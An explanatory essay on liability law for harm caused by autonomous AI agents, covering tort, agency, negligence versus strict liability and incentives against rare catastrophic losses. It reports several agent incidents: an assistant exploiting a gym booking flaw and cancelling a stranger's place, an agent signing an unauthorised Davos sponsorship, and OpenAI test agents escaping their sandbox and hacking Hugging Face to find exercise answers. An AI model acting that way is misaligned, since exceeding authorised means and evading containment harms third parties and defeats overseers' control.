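# Liability for harm caused by autonomous AI agents, and how it can make companies bear the risk of rare, very large losses

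## What liability is for, and why rare, very large losses are the hard case

Liability law determines who pays when one party harms another, and its application to AI agents is recent. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money, without a person approving each step. If an agent deletes a stranger's files or empties their bank account, the loss falls on the company behind the model, the business or person who put the agent to work, or the stranger. Most of the rules for deciding who bears the loss belong to tort law, the general law of injuries between people who may have no contract with each other. The United States still has little regulation of AI development. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that until that changes, judge-made tort law will be the main law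 governing the most advanced systems.

Liability rules also matter before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for damage has more reason to spend money on preventing it than one that expects to escape payment. The difficult case is a loss that is very unlikely but could exceed everything the company owns.

### How a tort claim works

A tort is a civil wrong, outside contract, for which the injured person can claim money, called damages. A surgeon who amputates the wrong leg may have committed a tort (Congressional Research Service, *Introduction to Tort Law*, 2023), and so may a motorist who causes a fatal crash while looking at a phone. The injured person (the plaintiff) sues the alleged wrongdoer (the defendant) in a civil court, even if the two have never dealt with each other. This matters for AI because a person harmed by someone else's agent has usually not accepted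 any terms of service.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, a tort case differs from a criminal prosecution in that the victim brings it rather than the state, a win ordinarily leads to money for the victim rather than prison for the defendant, and the plaintiff need only show that the claim is more probably true than not. The vast majority of cases settle before trial, so a company seldom learns what a claim is worth from a verdict and instead acts on its lawyers' forecast of one. Weil (2024) similarly argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that the expectation of liability shapes AI companies' decisions more than the awards themselves do.

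The plaintiff must prove an injury that the law recognises, usually to body or property, and that the defendant caused it. Proving causation means showing that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the connection was direct enough, which typically means that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated the injury. In most cases the plaintiff must also prove negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, but for some products and activities the law imposes strict liability, which does not depend on carelessness. Courts are less receptive to claims for purely financial loss, such as missed revenue. This limit is a problem for claims involving digital agents because much of the harm they can do is financial.

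A successful plaintiff receives compensatory damages, a sum meant to return them to their position before the injury. Someone who carelessly does $3,000 of damage to a neighbour's property may owe the neighbour $3,000. Awards can also cover harms that are harder to price, such as pain. In exceptional cases, a court may add punitive damages for egregious conduct.

### What damages are for

According to the Congressional Research Service, tort law is meant to compensate victims, deter harmful conduct and punish wrongdoers. These purposes sometimes conflict, and scholars have argued for more than a century about which of them explains tort law.

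The American jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., whose 1881 book *The Common Law* shaped the debate, thought tort law was a bad way to compensate people. Lawsuits are expensive, and they help only victims whose injurer was at fault and can afford to pay, so two people with the same broken leg can receive very different compensation. Insurance would compensate the injured at lower cost. Holmes concluded that the purpose of liability was to hold people responsible for the damage they cause and to deter them from creating dangers. In the twentieth century, the economists and lawyers who developed the economic analysis of law made deterrence central to their account.

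The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib objects that an incentive theory of liability can explain why a careless defendant should pay somebody, and separately why a victim should receive something (to make suing worthwhile), but not why this defendant owes this victim. On his view, called corrective justice, the claim rests entirely on the wrong the defendant did to the victim, and deterrence is a side effect.

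This account is persuasive in ordinary cases, but less so when the risk is enormous. Ramakrishnan, who also places justice between the parties at the core of tort doctrine, argues that with gigantic risks, such as a biological catastrophe, preventing harm plausibly matters far more than such justice. Compensation matters less too, because after a loss many times larger than the defendant's wealth, most victims will collect little whatever the court decides. So the main test of a liability rule for rare, very large losses is what it leads companies to do beforehand.

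### The parties, and how an agent differs from a tool

A typical case involves up to four parties. The developer is the company that trains or controls the underlying model. The deployer is the business or person that puts an agent into use, often on another company's model. The user gives the agent its task, and may be the same person as the deployer. The third party is outside this arrangement and suffers the harm.

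A minor incident in Australia in August 2026 involved all of them. A man asked his AI assistant to book him into a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a security flaw and used it to book classes months beyond the system's normal limit. When the man then asked it to move him up a waitlist, it found that customers could cancel each other's reservations, and it removed a stranger from the list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber security agency, noted that the man had not explicitly approved this step and that the agent could not reverse it.

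Several parties could be blamed for even a small harm caused by an AI agent. TNW's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website* names the user, the developers of OpenClaw (the agent software), the company whose model the agent used, and the gym, which had left its booking interface open. The agent itself cannot be liable, because "only a legal person can be liable at law," as the technology lawyer Hayden Delaney told ABC News.

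A chatbot's bad advice has no effect until somebody follows it, whereas an agent makes most decisions about what to do without a person. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) describes systems that interact with their environment independently, often with minimal or no human oversight. Users also give an agent a goal with little instruction on how to reach it, a feature that *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) includes in its definition. The man in Australia asked for a better place in the queue, and the agent chose the method.

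Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, imagine the same pattern with higher stakes. A user tells a model to make money, and it does so by hacking into bank accounts. Neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted this, though the developer could arguably have foreseen it. A court would have to work out who controlled the agent, what the user had authorised and how far the agent strayed from its assignment. *Acting with AI* (2026) identifies all three as important for liability in this setting.

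Weil and colleagues distinguish three ways AI systems can cause harm: a system may not be capable enough for the job, its goals may conflict with the user's, or a user may deliberately turn it to harm. They expect capability failures to become rarer and milder as the technology improves, while goal conflicts may do more damage as systems grow more powerful. They add that failures may be correlated if only a handful of companies make the underlying models, because one model's failure can affect many applications at once. They give the failure of an AI system in control of critical infrastructure as an example of a loss that could run to hundreds of billions of dollars.

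### Liability as a price on risk

Suppose a developer can release an agent now or spend three more months testing it. The developer gets the revenue from an early release, but the added risk falls mostly on other people, who have no say in the decision. Economists call this a negative externality, a cost that one party creates and others bear.

Liability substitutes for a bargain that developers and the people they put at risk cannot make. In principle, those people could pay the developer to be careful, or the developer could pay them to accept the danger. The economist Ronald Coase showed that if such bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient result under any legal rule. In practice, nobody can negotiate with every stranger an agent might affect. Liability instead makes the developer internalise the risk, which means bearing the cost of the risk it creates and therefore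 weighing that cost in its decisions.

In theory, a tax could do the same job, as it does for pollution. Weil explains that a tax suits AI less well because nobody can say with much confidence how much risk a particular decision at an AI company adds, whereas a government can measure a tonne of carbon dioxide and estimate the damage it does. When an AI system does cause harm, though, it should often be possible to trace the harm to a specific system and the people responsible for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues are less optimistic about tracing. If a criminal uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never find out that AI was involved. This objection looks strongest for small, scattered harms, since a disaster on the scale of a failed power grid would at least attract investigators.

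The economic view accepts some accidents, because it treats a precaution as worth buying only when it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent. A speed limit of five miles an hour would save many lives, but no country adopts one because people would lose too much in other ways. Harm that has not yet happened is usually measured as expected harm, which is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Expected harm can be large even when the loss is unlikely. Weil gives the example of a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of damage, for which the expected harm is $2 billion.

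A small probability of a very large loss is called a tail risk because such outcomes lie in the tail of a probability distribution.

### A worked example

Suppose an agent system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss to third parties. The developer can cut that chance to 1 in 5,000 by spending $60 million a year on precautions, such as closer monitoring and tighter limits on what the agent may access. These figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real system's risk.

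| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss each year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Expected harm each year | $100 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the precaution each year | none | $60 million |
| Total expected cost each year | $100 million | $80 million |
| Chance of ten years with no loss | 99.0% | 99.8% |

The precaution costs $60 million a year and reduces expected harm by $80 million a year, a net gain to society of $20 million, so the developer ought to take it. The question is which legal rules make it do so.

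Under the simplest rule, the developer pays for whatever loss its system causes. If it expects to pay the full $100 billion, it faces the same costs and benefits as society and buys the precaution. The precaution lowers the yearly chance of the loss by 0.0008 (one in 1,000 minus one in 5,000), so each year it saves the developer, on average, 0.0008 times the amount it expects to pay if the loss occurs. That saving exceeds the precaution's $60 million price only if the developer expects to pay more than $75 billion. A developer that expects to pay $50 billion would save only $40 million a year, so it will decline the precaution if it considers only the money. The threshold depends on the precaution's price. If a precaution with the same effect were priced at $5 million a year, it would be worth buying for any developer that expected to pay more than $6.25 billion.

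An article in Lawfare on liability for AI agents notes that companies often weigh ethics and reputation as well as money, but defends the economic baseline as a useful framework. A developer with a strong conscience might buy the precaution under any rule, so the law matters most for other developers.

A more ordinary risk can have the same expected harm as the one in the example. If a product causes 1,000 accidents a year and each costs the victim $100,000, the yearly total is also $100 million. The company sees the bills every year and can pay each one, and an insurer can estimate next year's bills from last year's. If a precaution costing $60 million a year cuts the number of accidents to 200, the company sees the saving within twelve months. With the rare $100 billion loss, the company will most likely see no accident for a decade whether or not it takes the precaution, so the only difference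 it can see is the $600 million it has spent.

Liability can make companies account for the cost of frequent small accidents but fail to do so for a single huge one, for several reasons. Victims may be unable to prove that the developer was at fault. The damages may exceed the company's assets, and then, as van der Merwe and colleagues observe, tort law gives the company no financial reason to guard against the part it could never pay. Developers, insurers and courts have no past losses from which to estimate the odds. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* counts a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI, but they allege wrongful death, mental distress and public nuisance, and are little help in estimating the frequency of a $100 billion accident. Much of the harm may also fall on people in other countries, whose courts may have no practical means of collecting from the developer.

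## Who answers for what an AI agent does

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises to measure their abilities and had not applied the full safeguards it uses for released models. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part on 21 July and said the agents had been looking for the answers to the exercises, which they inferred Hugging Face might hold.

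Hugging Face was the main victim. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran code on dozens of its servers, obtained a limited amount of private data and gained credentials for its messaging platform. They copied some private test data into a public dataset and got into one account on each of four other online services.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI says its own monitoring raised an alert on 19 July and its staff linked it to Hugging Face the next day. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI instead learned of the attack from Hugging Face. The discrepancy matters legally because a company looks more careless if it cannot tell when its agents have escaped.

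The damage was far smaller than the $100 billion loss in the worked example, but the incident is a good test case because OpenAI trained the model, ran the agents and set their task, so there is no separate deployer or user to blame. The remaining question is whether the law treats an act that no human ordered as the company's responsibility. The law has several ways to make someone pay for such an act, and each can fail at a different point if the act was unexpected.

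### The agent as a tool

The simplest approach treats the agent as a tool and holds the person using it liable for harm if the claimant proves that the user was careless or intended it. This works well when a person controls each step. *Acting with AI* limits the approach to such cases, for example a text editor that returns a bounded result and leaves the user to decide what to do with it.

Courts have extended the same reasoning to automated systems. Solicitors Journal describes *Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 case in which trading programs made deals at about 250 times the market rate after a failure in Quoine's systems. Singapore's Court of Appeal had to decide whether one side had known about the mistake, and the majority looked at what the programmer had in mind when writing the program. That is reasonable for software that always does the same thing with the same input. But no programmer writes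 code telling an AI agent to break into another company, so a court considering the intrusion on Hugging Face would find no programmer who had that intrusion in mind.

Under a California law known as AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot escape liability just by arguing that the system acted autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case, and *Acting with AI* notes that the law does not settle how to divide responsibility between the developer and the user.

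### Agency law and the limits of authority

Agency law governs people who act on behalf of another person or company, called the principal. A purchasing manager who orders supplies for a company, for example, is its agent. To hold the principal to what the agent did, a claimant must show that the agent had authority. Actual authority comes from the principal's instructions. Apparent authority arises when the principal's conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent may act for it.

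When an AI agent does something unexpected, it has usually acted outside its instructions, so the claimant has to rely on apparent authority. That may help a supplier who accepted an order from the agent in good faith, but it does not help Hugging Face, which never agreed to deal with OpenAI's agents and had no beliefs about what they were allowed to do.

In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt finds agency law more useful for describing what can go wrong. An agent often knows more than its principal, has discretion over how to do the job and may not be loyal. Principals usually respond by rewarding good work, monitoring the agent and punishing misconduct. Kolt argues that these remedies may work poorly on systems that make decisions people cannot interpret, at a speed and scale people cannot match. In *Inherent and Emergent Liability Issues in LLM-Based Agentic Systems*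 (2025), Gabison and Xian take the same approach to agents built on language models, including systems of several agents, and call for designs that make responsibility easier to trace. Both works are persuasive about the problem of delegation, but agency law assumes that the agent is a person with its own duties and money, which an AI agent is not.

### The employee analogy

Vicarious liability makes one party answer for another's wrong, most commonly an employer for an employee's. The claimant must prove that the employee committed a tort within the scope of the job, but not that the employer did anything wrong. This would greatly help the victim of an AI agent, because the hardest thing to prove is often that a specific person made a specific mistake.

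Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face incident, they would read like a criminal indictment with a confession in it. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the remark as a summary of the case for holding OpenAI responsible.

English law probably does not allow the substitution. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it (Fountain Court, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement does not bind courts, but they are likely to consider it. It deals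 with harm that nobody caused deliberately.

Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains the Taskforce's reasoning that an employer is vicariously liable only for a wrong for which someone else is liable first. An AI system cannot itself be liable, so a company cannot be vicariously liable for what the system does. The company can still be vicariously liable for a human employee who misuses AI. On this view, OpenAI would not be liable as an employer for what its agents do, though it might be liable for an engineer who set up the test carelessly.

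The Taskforce recognises an exception for duties that a party cannot hand over to anyone else, such as a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely or an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work. If an AI system causes the harm that such a duty is meant to prevent, the hospital or employer is likely to be liable even if it used the system carefully. This helps patients and employees, but a party seldom owes such a duty to a stranger on the internet.

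Even if a court accepted the comparison with employees, the employer might still not be liable for an unexpected act. Employers are generally liable for accidents during a detour, which is a small departure from the job, such as a delivery driver taking a longer road to buy lunch. They are generally not liable for accidents during a frolic, in which the employee goes off on business of their own, such as driving the van to another city for a holiday. When the driver is human, the victim of a frolic can at least sue the driver.

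### Working through a case: the Davos sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (June 2026) proposes a way to choose between these analogies. The main evidence is the interaction log, a time-stamped record of the user's instructions and the agent's messages, actions and requests for approval. A court would identify the step that caused the harm and ask four questions. Did a human set an overall goal? Does a chain of smaller goals connect that goal to the harmful step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did the agent cross a high-risk line, for instance by making a legally binding commitment, without asking for confirmation?

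In one of its cases, Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman, and agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he could not pay, and the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

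The agent pursued the goal Heyneman had set, but the sponsorship was a means he had not authorised. Here the framework uses the test that separates employees from independent contractors. A client who tells a builder what to build but leaves the method to the builder is generally not liable for the builder's careless methods. Heyneman likewise chose the result and left the method to the agent, so his liability would depend on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the sponsorship. A general request for meetings should not count as approval of a five-figure payment.

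The loss would then shift towards whoever built or deployed an agent that could negotiate and agree to payments without a spending limit or a request for confirmation. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to sign contracts, a court could reduce his claim or make him bear part of the loss. Under ordinary agency law, a court would also ask whether anything Heyneman did had led the businessman to think the agent could make agreements on Heyneman's behalf.

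Under the framework, an agent is on a frolic if the log shows that it took up a goal its user never saw. The user is then not liable, and the developer is liable for a defective design, whether or not it was careless. The intrusion on Hugging Face only partly fits this category. Most of it served the exercises OpenAI had set, which makes it an unauthorised means. But OpenAI found that some agents had stopped working on their own exercises and were gathering access and information for the group. OpenAI would probably pay either way, but victims might have to prove a failure to constrain the agents for one part of the incident and only a defective design for another.

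A weakness of the contractor analogy is that it protects users more the less they supervise, because only a user who checks the agent's steps has approved its methods. *Acting with AI* partly answers this by increasing the user's share of the blame when they knowingly switch the agent to a more autonomous mode. The companies best placed to keep the log are often the ones it might incriminate, so the paper proposes that courts draw conclusions against a company whose records are missing or selective. For very large losses, an advantage of the framework is that it directs liability towards the party that can redesign the system, which is usually also the party with the most money.

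### Carelessness by the people behind the agent

A claimant can avoid the problem of the agent's legal status by suing a person or company for their own carelessness. An employer who hires a driver with a record of drunken crashes is negligent in choosing that driver, apart from any vicarious liability. A business may likewise be negligent if it picks an AI agent unsuited to the job, gives the agent more access than it needs, or fails to monitor it. The claimant must prove that the business knew or should have known of the danger, that a reasonable business would have acted differently, and that doing so would have prevented the harm.

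The first of these points is a problem when an agent does something unexpected. A deployer that has only seen an agent behave well has little reason to expect a break-in. The deployer may also be unable to examine the underlying model, which another company controls.

A claim against the developer has the same elements, but the developer has run the tests and seen the failures. In the OpenAI case, the company has acknowledged that one of its teams noticed an agent getting forbidden internet access in late May, more than a month before the intrusion. When agent activity caused an outage in early July, OpenAI fixed some weaknesses and resumed the tests. The leaders handling that outage did not know how significant the earlier observations were. A claimant would argue that a reasonable company passes such warnings on. OpenAI could reply that the signs were scattered and look clearer in hindsight.

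Liability depends heavily on how precisely the developer must have foreseen the harm. Nobody could have predicted that these agents would break into this company by this path. *Acting with AI* discusses an argument by the legal scholar Anat Lior that courts should ask more generally whether failures of this type were foreseeable. The paper accepts that this test helps to establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not show how to divide blame among several parties. That objection is weak when one company fills every role, as OpenAI did, but stronger when a hospital, a software firm and a model developer all contributed to the system.

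The UK Taskforce applies the ordinary rules of negligence and reaches a position fairly favourable to developers. According to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*, it concludes that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable downstream harm. Penningtons Manches Cooper, in *AI liability enters the real world*, applies the Taskforce's statement to the Hugging Face incident. The firm expects judges to be unpersuaded by the argument that the AI did it, and to ask about duty, foreseeability, causation and reasonable care as in any other case. The two positions are compatible, but a developer's exposure depends heavily on which harms count as unforeseeable. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees the remaining gaps in liability as especially serious for model developers.

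A May 2026 discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government body, was more tentative. Solicitors Journal reports that it gathered views from government, universities, lawyers and industry without reaching firm conclusions. Like the UK statement, it found that contract and negligence law can deal with many cases, but that both may need adapting. It also discussed strict liability, drawing on the old English rule that people are liable if something dangerous they bring onto their land escapes. Supporters value the certainty this would give victims, while critics worry that it would treat careful and careless companies alike.

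California's lawsuit against OpenAI addresses foreseeability, although it is not a negligence claim. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because, he alleges, OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That may be a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but in a negligence case it could hurt OpenAI by suggesting that the company could have foreseen the danger.

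Bonta relies on the law of public nuisance, which covers unreasonable interference with the public, and on a statute against unfair business practices. He wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices he objects to. None of this would compensate Hugging Face, and a company's profits from a risky practice may be far smaller than the harm the practice could cause.

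Uncertainty about who will have to pay weakens the incentive to prevent a rare disaster. In the worked example, the developer buys the precaution only if it expects to pay more than $75 billion for a disaster. Suppose it could afford the whole $100 billion loss but thinks the victims have a 60 percent chance of winning in court. It then expects to pay $60 billion, so the precaution would save it $48 million a year, which is less than the precaution costs, and it declines. This assumes that taking the precaution would not change the victims' chances of winning, though under a negligence rule it often would.

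### The intent gap in computer-crime law

A human who did what OpenAI's agents did would almost certainly face charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US federal hacking law, which also lets some victims sue for damages. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant gained access without authorisation and knew the facts that made it unauthorised. In the Hugging Face case, the agents gained access without any human at OpenAI intending it.

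Lawyers disagree about how wide this gap is. Leonard Bailey, who formerly led a cybersecurity unit at the Department of Justice, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the current statute for these hacks. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident could say it did not know what its agents could do, and that after several incidents, a company that lets it happen again does so knowingly. The argument has some moral force, but it blurs a distinction usually made in criminal law between knowing that agents sometimes break into computers and knowing that a particular agent is about to break into a particular computer.

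Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have introduced a bill to close the gap. Hawley had earlier described the plan as liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The bill, called the AI Agent Accountability Act, would amend the hacking statute and create criminal and civil liability. According to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), those who operate an agent would be liable if they knew it would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking. The report says a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

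Under the bill, a developer's liability would depend on whether it took reasonable care rather than on what it intended. OpenAI could hardly deny knowing that its agents were able to hack, since it was measuring that ability, so a case against it would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. Operators would get more protection, because the claimant or prosecutor would have to prove what the operator actually knew. Murphy has said that executives might go to prison, a threat that does not depend on how much money the company has. The bill is narrow, however. An agent might wreck a power grid and do $100 billion of damage without hacking, by using access its operator had properly given it. Ohm, who also sees a place for criminal law, urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

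### Contracts that move the loss

Companies that supply and use AI agents can shift liability among themselves by contract. The law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper expects contracts to remain the main way of allocating responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI system. In an indemnity clause, one company promises to reimburse another for claims that outsiders bring. A limitation clause caps what one party can recover from the other. These clauses do not bind a victim who never signed them, so the victim can still sue any company that is liable in tort.

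How much an indemnity protects a developer depends on the size of the loss. Suppose a deployer worth $500 million agrees to indemnify the developer against all claims. After a $10 million accident, the victims may collect from the developer, but the deployer reimburses it in full. After a $100 billion accident, the developer can recover at most $500 million and remains exposed to the other $99.5 billion. The indemnity therefore removes the developer's financial reason to prevent ordinary accidents but barely reduces its exposure to the largest ones. That remaining exposure is only partly reassuring, because the developer also has less reason to investigate the causes of small accidents when they cost it nothing.

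A clause limiting what the deployer can recover from the developer can do more damage to the developer's incentive to make its model safer. If victims can prove that the deployer was careless but cannot prove that the developer was, they will sue only the deployer. The deployer will go bankrupt after paying $500 million, and the clause may let it or its creditors recover only a small sum from the developer. Victims then bear most of the loss, and the developer, which could have made the model safer, pays almost nothing.

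### Several causes of one loss

Large accidents rarely have a single cause. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses in another company's software and in Hugging Face's own systems. If Hugging Face sued, OpenAI might argue that Hugging Face's poor security contributed to the damage and should reduce the award. English law calls this partial defence contributory negligence. The UK Taskforce gives the example of a driver who follows an AI-planned route knowing that it is dangerous and that a safer one exists.

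The usual test of causation, whether the harm would have happened anyway, can fail badly when several parties are at fault. Suppose three companies each carelessly release agents that flood the same payment network with requests. The network can handle one flood but not two, so it collapses. Each company can truthfully say that the other two floods would have caused the collapse anyway, so under the usual test none of them would be liable.

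Under English law, where several parties have each breached a duty and contributed to a single harm, a claimant may only need to prove that a defendant materially contributed to the damage. Courts already use this approach for industrial disease and medical negligence, and Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce sees no reason in principle why it could not apply to AI.

When several parties are liable, the law must decide how much the victim can collect from each. Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. A developer with an 80 percent share of the $100 billion loss and a 90 percent chance of losing in court expects to pay $72 billion. That is under the $75 billion threshold, so it does not take the precaution. It would have taken the precaution if only one of these factors had reduced its expected payment, which would then have been $80 billion or $90 billion.

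Under joint and several liability, victims can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, which must then try to recover the others' shares. If the deployer is worth only $500 million, the developer expects to bear nearly all of the loss when the victims win. With the same 90 percent chance of losing, it expects to pay about $89.6 billion, so it buys the precaution. The rule can be harsh on a wealthy company that played a small part, such as a cloud provider that ignored one warning, so many American states have restricted it.

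## Liability with and without fault: how each rule affects precaution

The company legally responsible for an AI agent may have to pay for any harm the agent causes (strict liability) or only when the company was careless (negligence). In the standard economic model, both rules lead companies to take the same precautions, provided that courts work well and the company can pay. The rules differ mainly in how much risky activity they allow and in what happens when courts make mistakes.

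### The Hand formula

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from a case about a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a Manhattan pier after two men from a tug had adjusted its mooring lines. It hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller made a hole that sank it. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, but its attendant had left the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak. The court had to decide whether the barge's owner had also been careless, which would reduce what it could recover from the other parties.

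Judge Learned Hand, in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), reasoned that a barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break away (P), the size of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if B is less than P times L. Hand put no numbers into the formula. He held that in a crowded wartime harbour, where barges were constantly being moved, the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. The owner therefore bore a third of the damage from the sinking.

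When a company can choose how much care to take, a court should apply the formula by comparing the cost of each extra precaution with the extra expected harm it prevents. In the worked example, the first precaution costs $60 million and prevents $80 million of expected harm each year. Suppose the developer could add a second precaution for $12 million a year, which would cut the chance of disaster from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000. A literal reading of the formula would require it, because expected harm before this step is $20 million a year. But the second precaution would prevent only $10 million of that harm, which is less than it costs.

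### Why both rules can lead to the same precaution

Economists write the total cost of a risk as x + p(x)H, where x is spending on care, H is the harm if an accident happens, and p(x) is the probability of an accident, which falls as spending on care rises. The efficient level of care, x*, minimizes this total. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), the economist Steven Shavell credits a 1973 paper by John Prather Brown with first showing that strict liability and negligence both lead to x*.

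Under strict liability, the company spends x on care and expects to pay p(x)H in damages. Its costs are the same as society's, so it chooses x*. Under negligence, suppose courts define reasonable care as x*. A company that spends x* owes no damages, so it has no reason to spend more. If it spends less, it must pay for any accident, and its expected cost is x + p(x)H. That is at least x* + p(x*)H, which is more than x*, so the company again chooses x*.

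The table shows how this applies to the developer in the worked example, assuming courts regard the first precaution as reasonable care. Figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| Developer's choice | Total cost to society | Developer's cost under strict liability | Developer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| First precaution only | 80 | 80 | 60 |
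| Both precautions | 82 | 82 | 72 |

The first precaution is the developer's cheapest choice under either rule. Negligence gives the developer a stronger reason to buy it, because the precaution then saves $40 million overall, instead of the $20 million it saves under strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that has taken the precaution does not pay for the accidents that still happen.

That extra incentive can make up for some doubt about the outcome of a lawsuit. Suppose the developer thinks that victims have a 70 percent chance of proving that its agent caused their loss. Under strict liability, the precaution saves it 70 percent of $80 million, or $56 million, so it declines to spend the $60 million that the precaution costs. Under negligence, a careful developer is sure to escape liability, so the precaution saves it 70 percent of $100 million, or $70 million, and it takes the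 precaution.

The advantage depends on how courts treat causation. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, distinguish between making a careless defendant pay for all the harm and only for the harm its carelessness added. Under the second approach, a careless developer expects to pay $80 million a year, not $100 million, and the extra incentive disappears. But if investigators cannot tell whether the precaution would have stopped a particular disaster, victims might still recover in full, because a precaution that prevents four disasters in five would probably have prevented that one.

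Whether both rules work equally well depends on demanding assumptions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) includes among these that companies are perfectly rational and informed, courts work properly and there are no market failures. The company must also be able to pay, and few could cover a $100 billion loss.

### How much risky activity takes place

The harm an activity does depends on how much people do it as well as how carefully they do it. Economists call these the activity level and the care level. A driver can reduce the risk of harm by driving fewer miles or by driving more cautiously. For AI agents, the activity level includes how many agents a company runs, which jobs it gives them and whether it releases a product at all.

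Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) showed that a negligence rule leads to too much risky activity even when everybody takes proper care. A careful driver who hits a pedestrian owes nothing, so the driver ignores the risk to pedestrians when deciding whether to make a trip. Under strict liability, the driver would make the trip only if its value exceeded its expected harm. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts ask whether a driver was speeding but do not investigate whether the amount of driving was socially desirable.

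Suppose a deployment is worth $70 million a year to the developer before it pays for safety. With the $60 million precaution, $20 million of expected harm remains. Under negligence, the developer does not pay for that harm, so it makes $10 million a year and goes ahead. Society loses $10 million a year, because the deployment produces $70 million of value and costs $80 million. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that loss, so it cancels the deployment.

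The same reasoning applies to the number of agents. If a company runs z agents and gains b(z) from them, society's net gain is b(z) − z(x + p(x)H), where p(x) is now the chance that any one agent causes an accident. A strictly liable company keeps adding agents until the gain from one more equals x* + p(x*)H. Under negligence, it continues until that gain falls to x*. The difference is p(x*)H, the expected harm per agent that remains despite reasonable care.

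Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk that agents harm third parties. The answer depends partly on how much risk remains. If reasonable care reduced the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss to one in a million, the remaining expected harm would be $100,000 a year, and the choice between negligence and strict liability would hardly affect the amount of activity. At 1 in 5,000, the expected harm would be $20 million a year, enough for the choice of rule to change which products are worth releasing.

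Under negligence, a company's prices can omit the cost of unavoidable accidents, so customers buy too much. Shavell gives the example of taxi companies, which carry too many passengers because their fares leave out this cost. A developer could likewise charge too little for access to its agents, and businesses would use them for jobs that are not worth the risk.

Courts could in theory treat excessive activity as negligence, but Shavell explains that they would then have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. The economist A. Mitchell Polinsky added that even if courts set the right output for each company, too many companies might enter the market. Judges are badly placed to decide whether the market needed another AI developer, though they can ask whether a developer monitored its agents.

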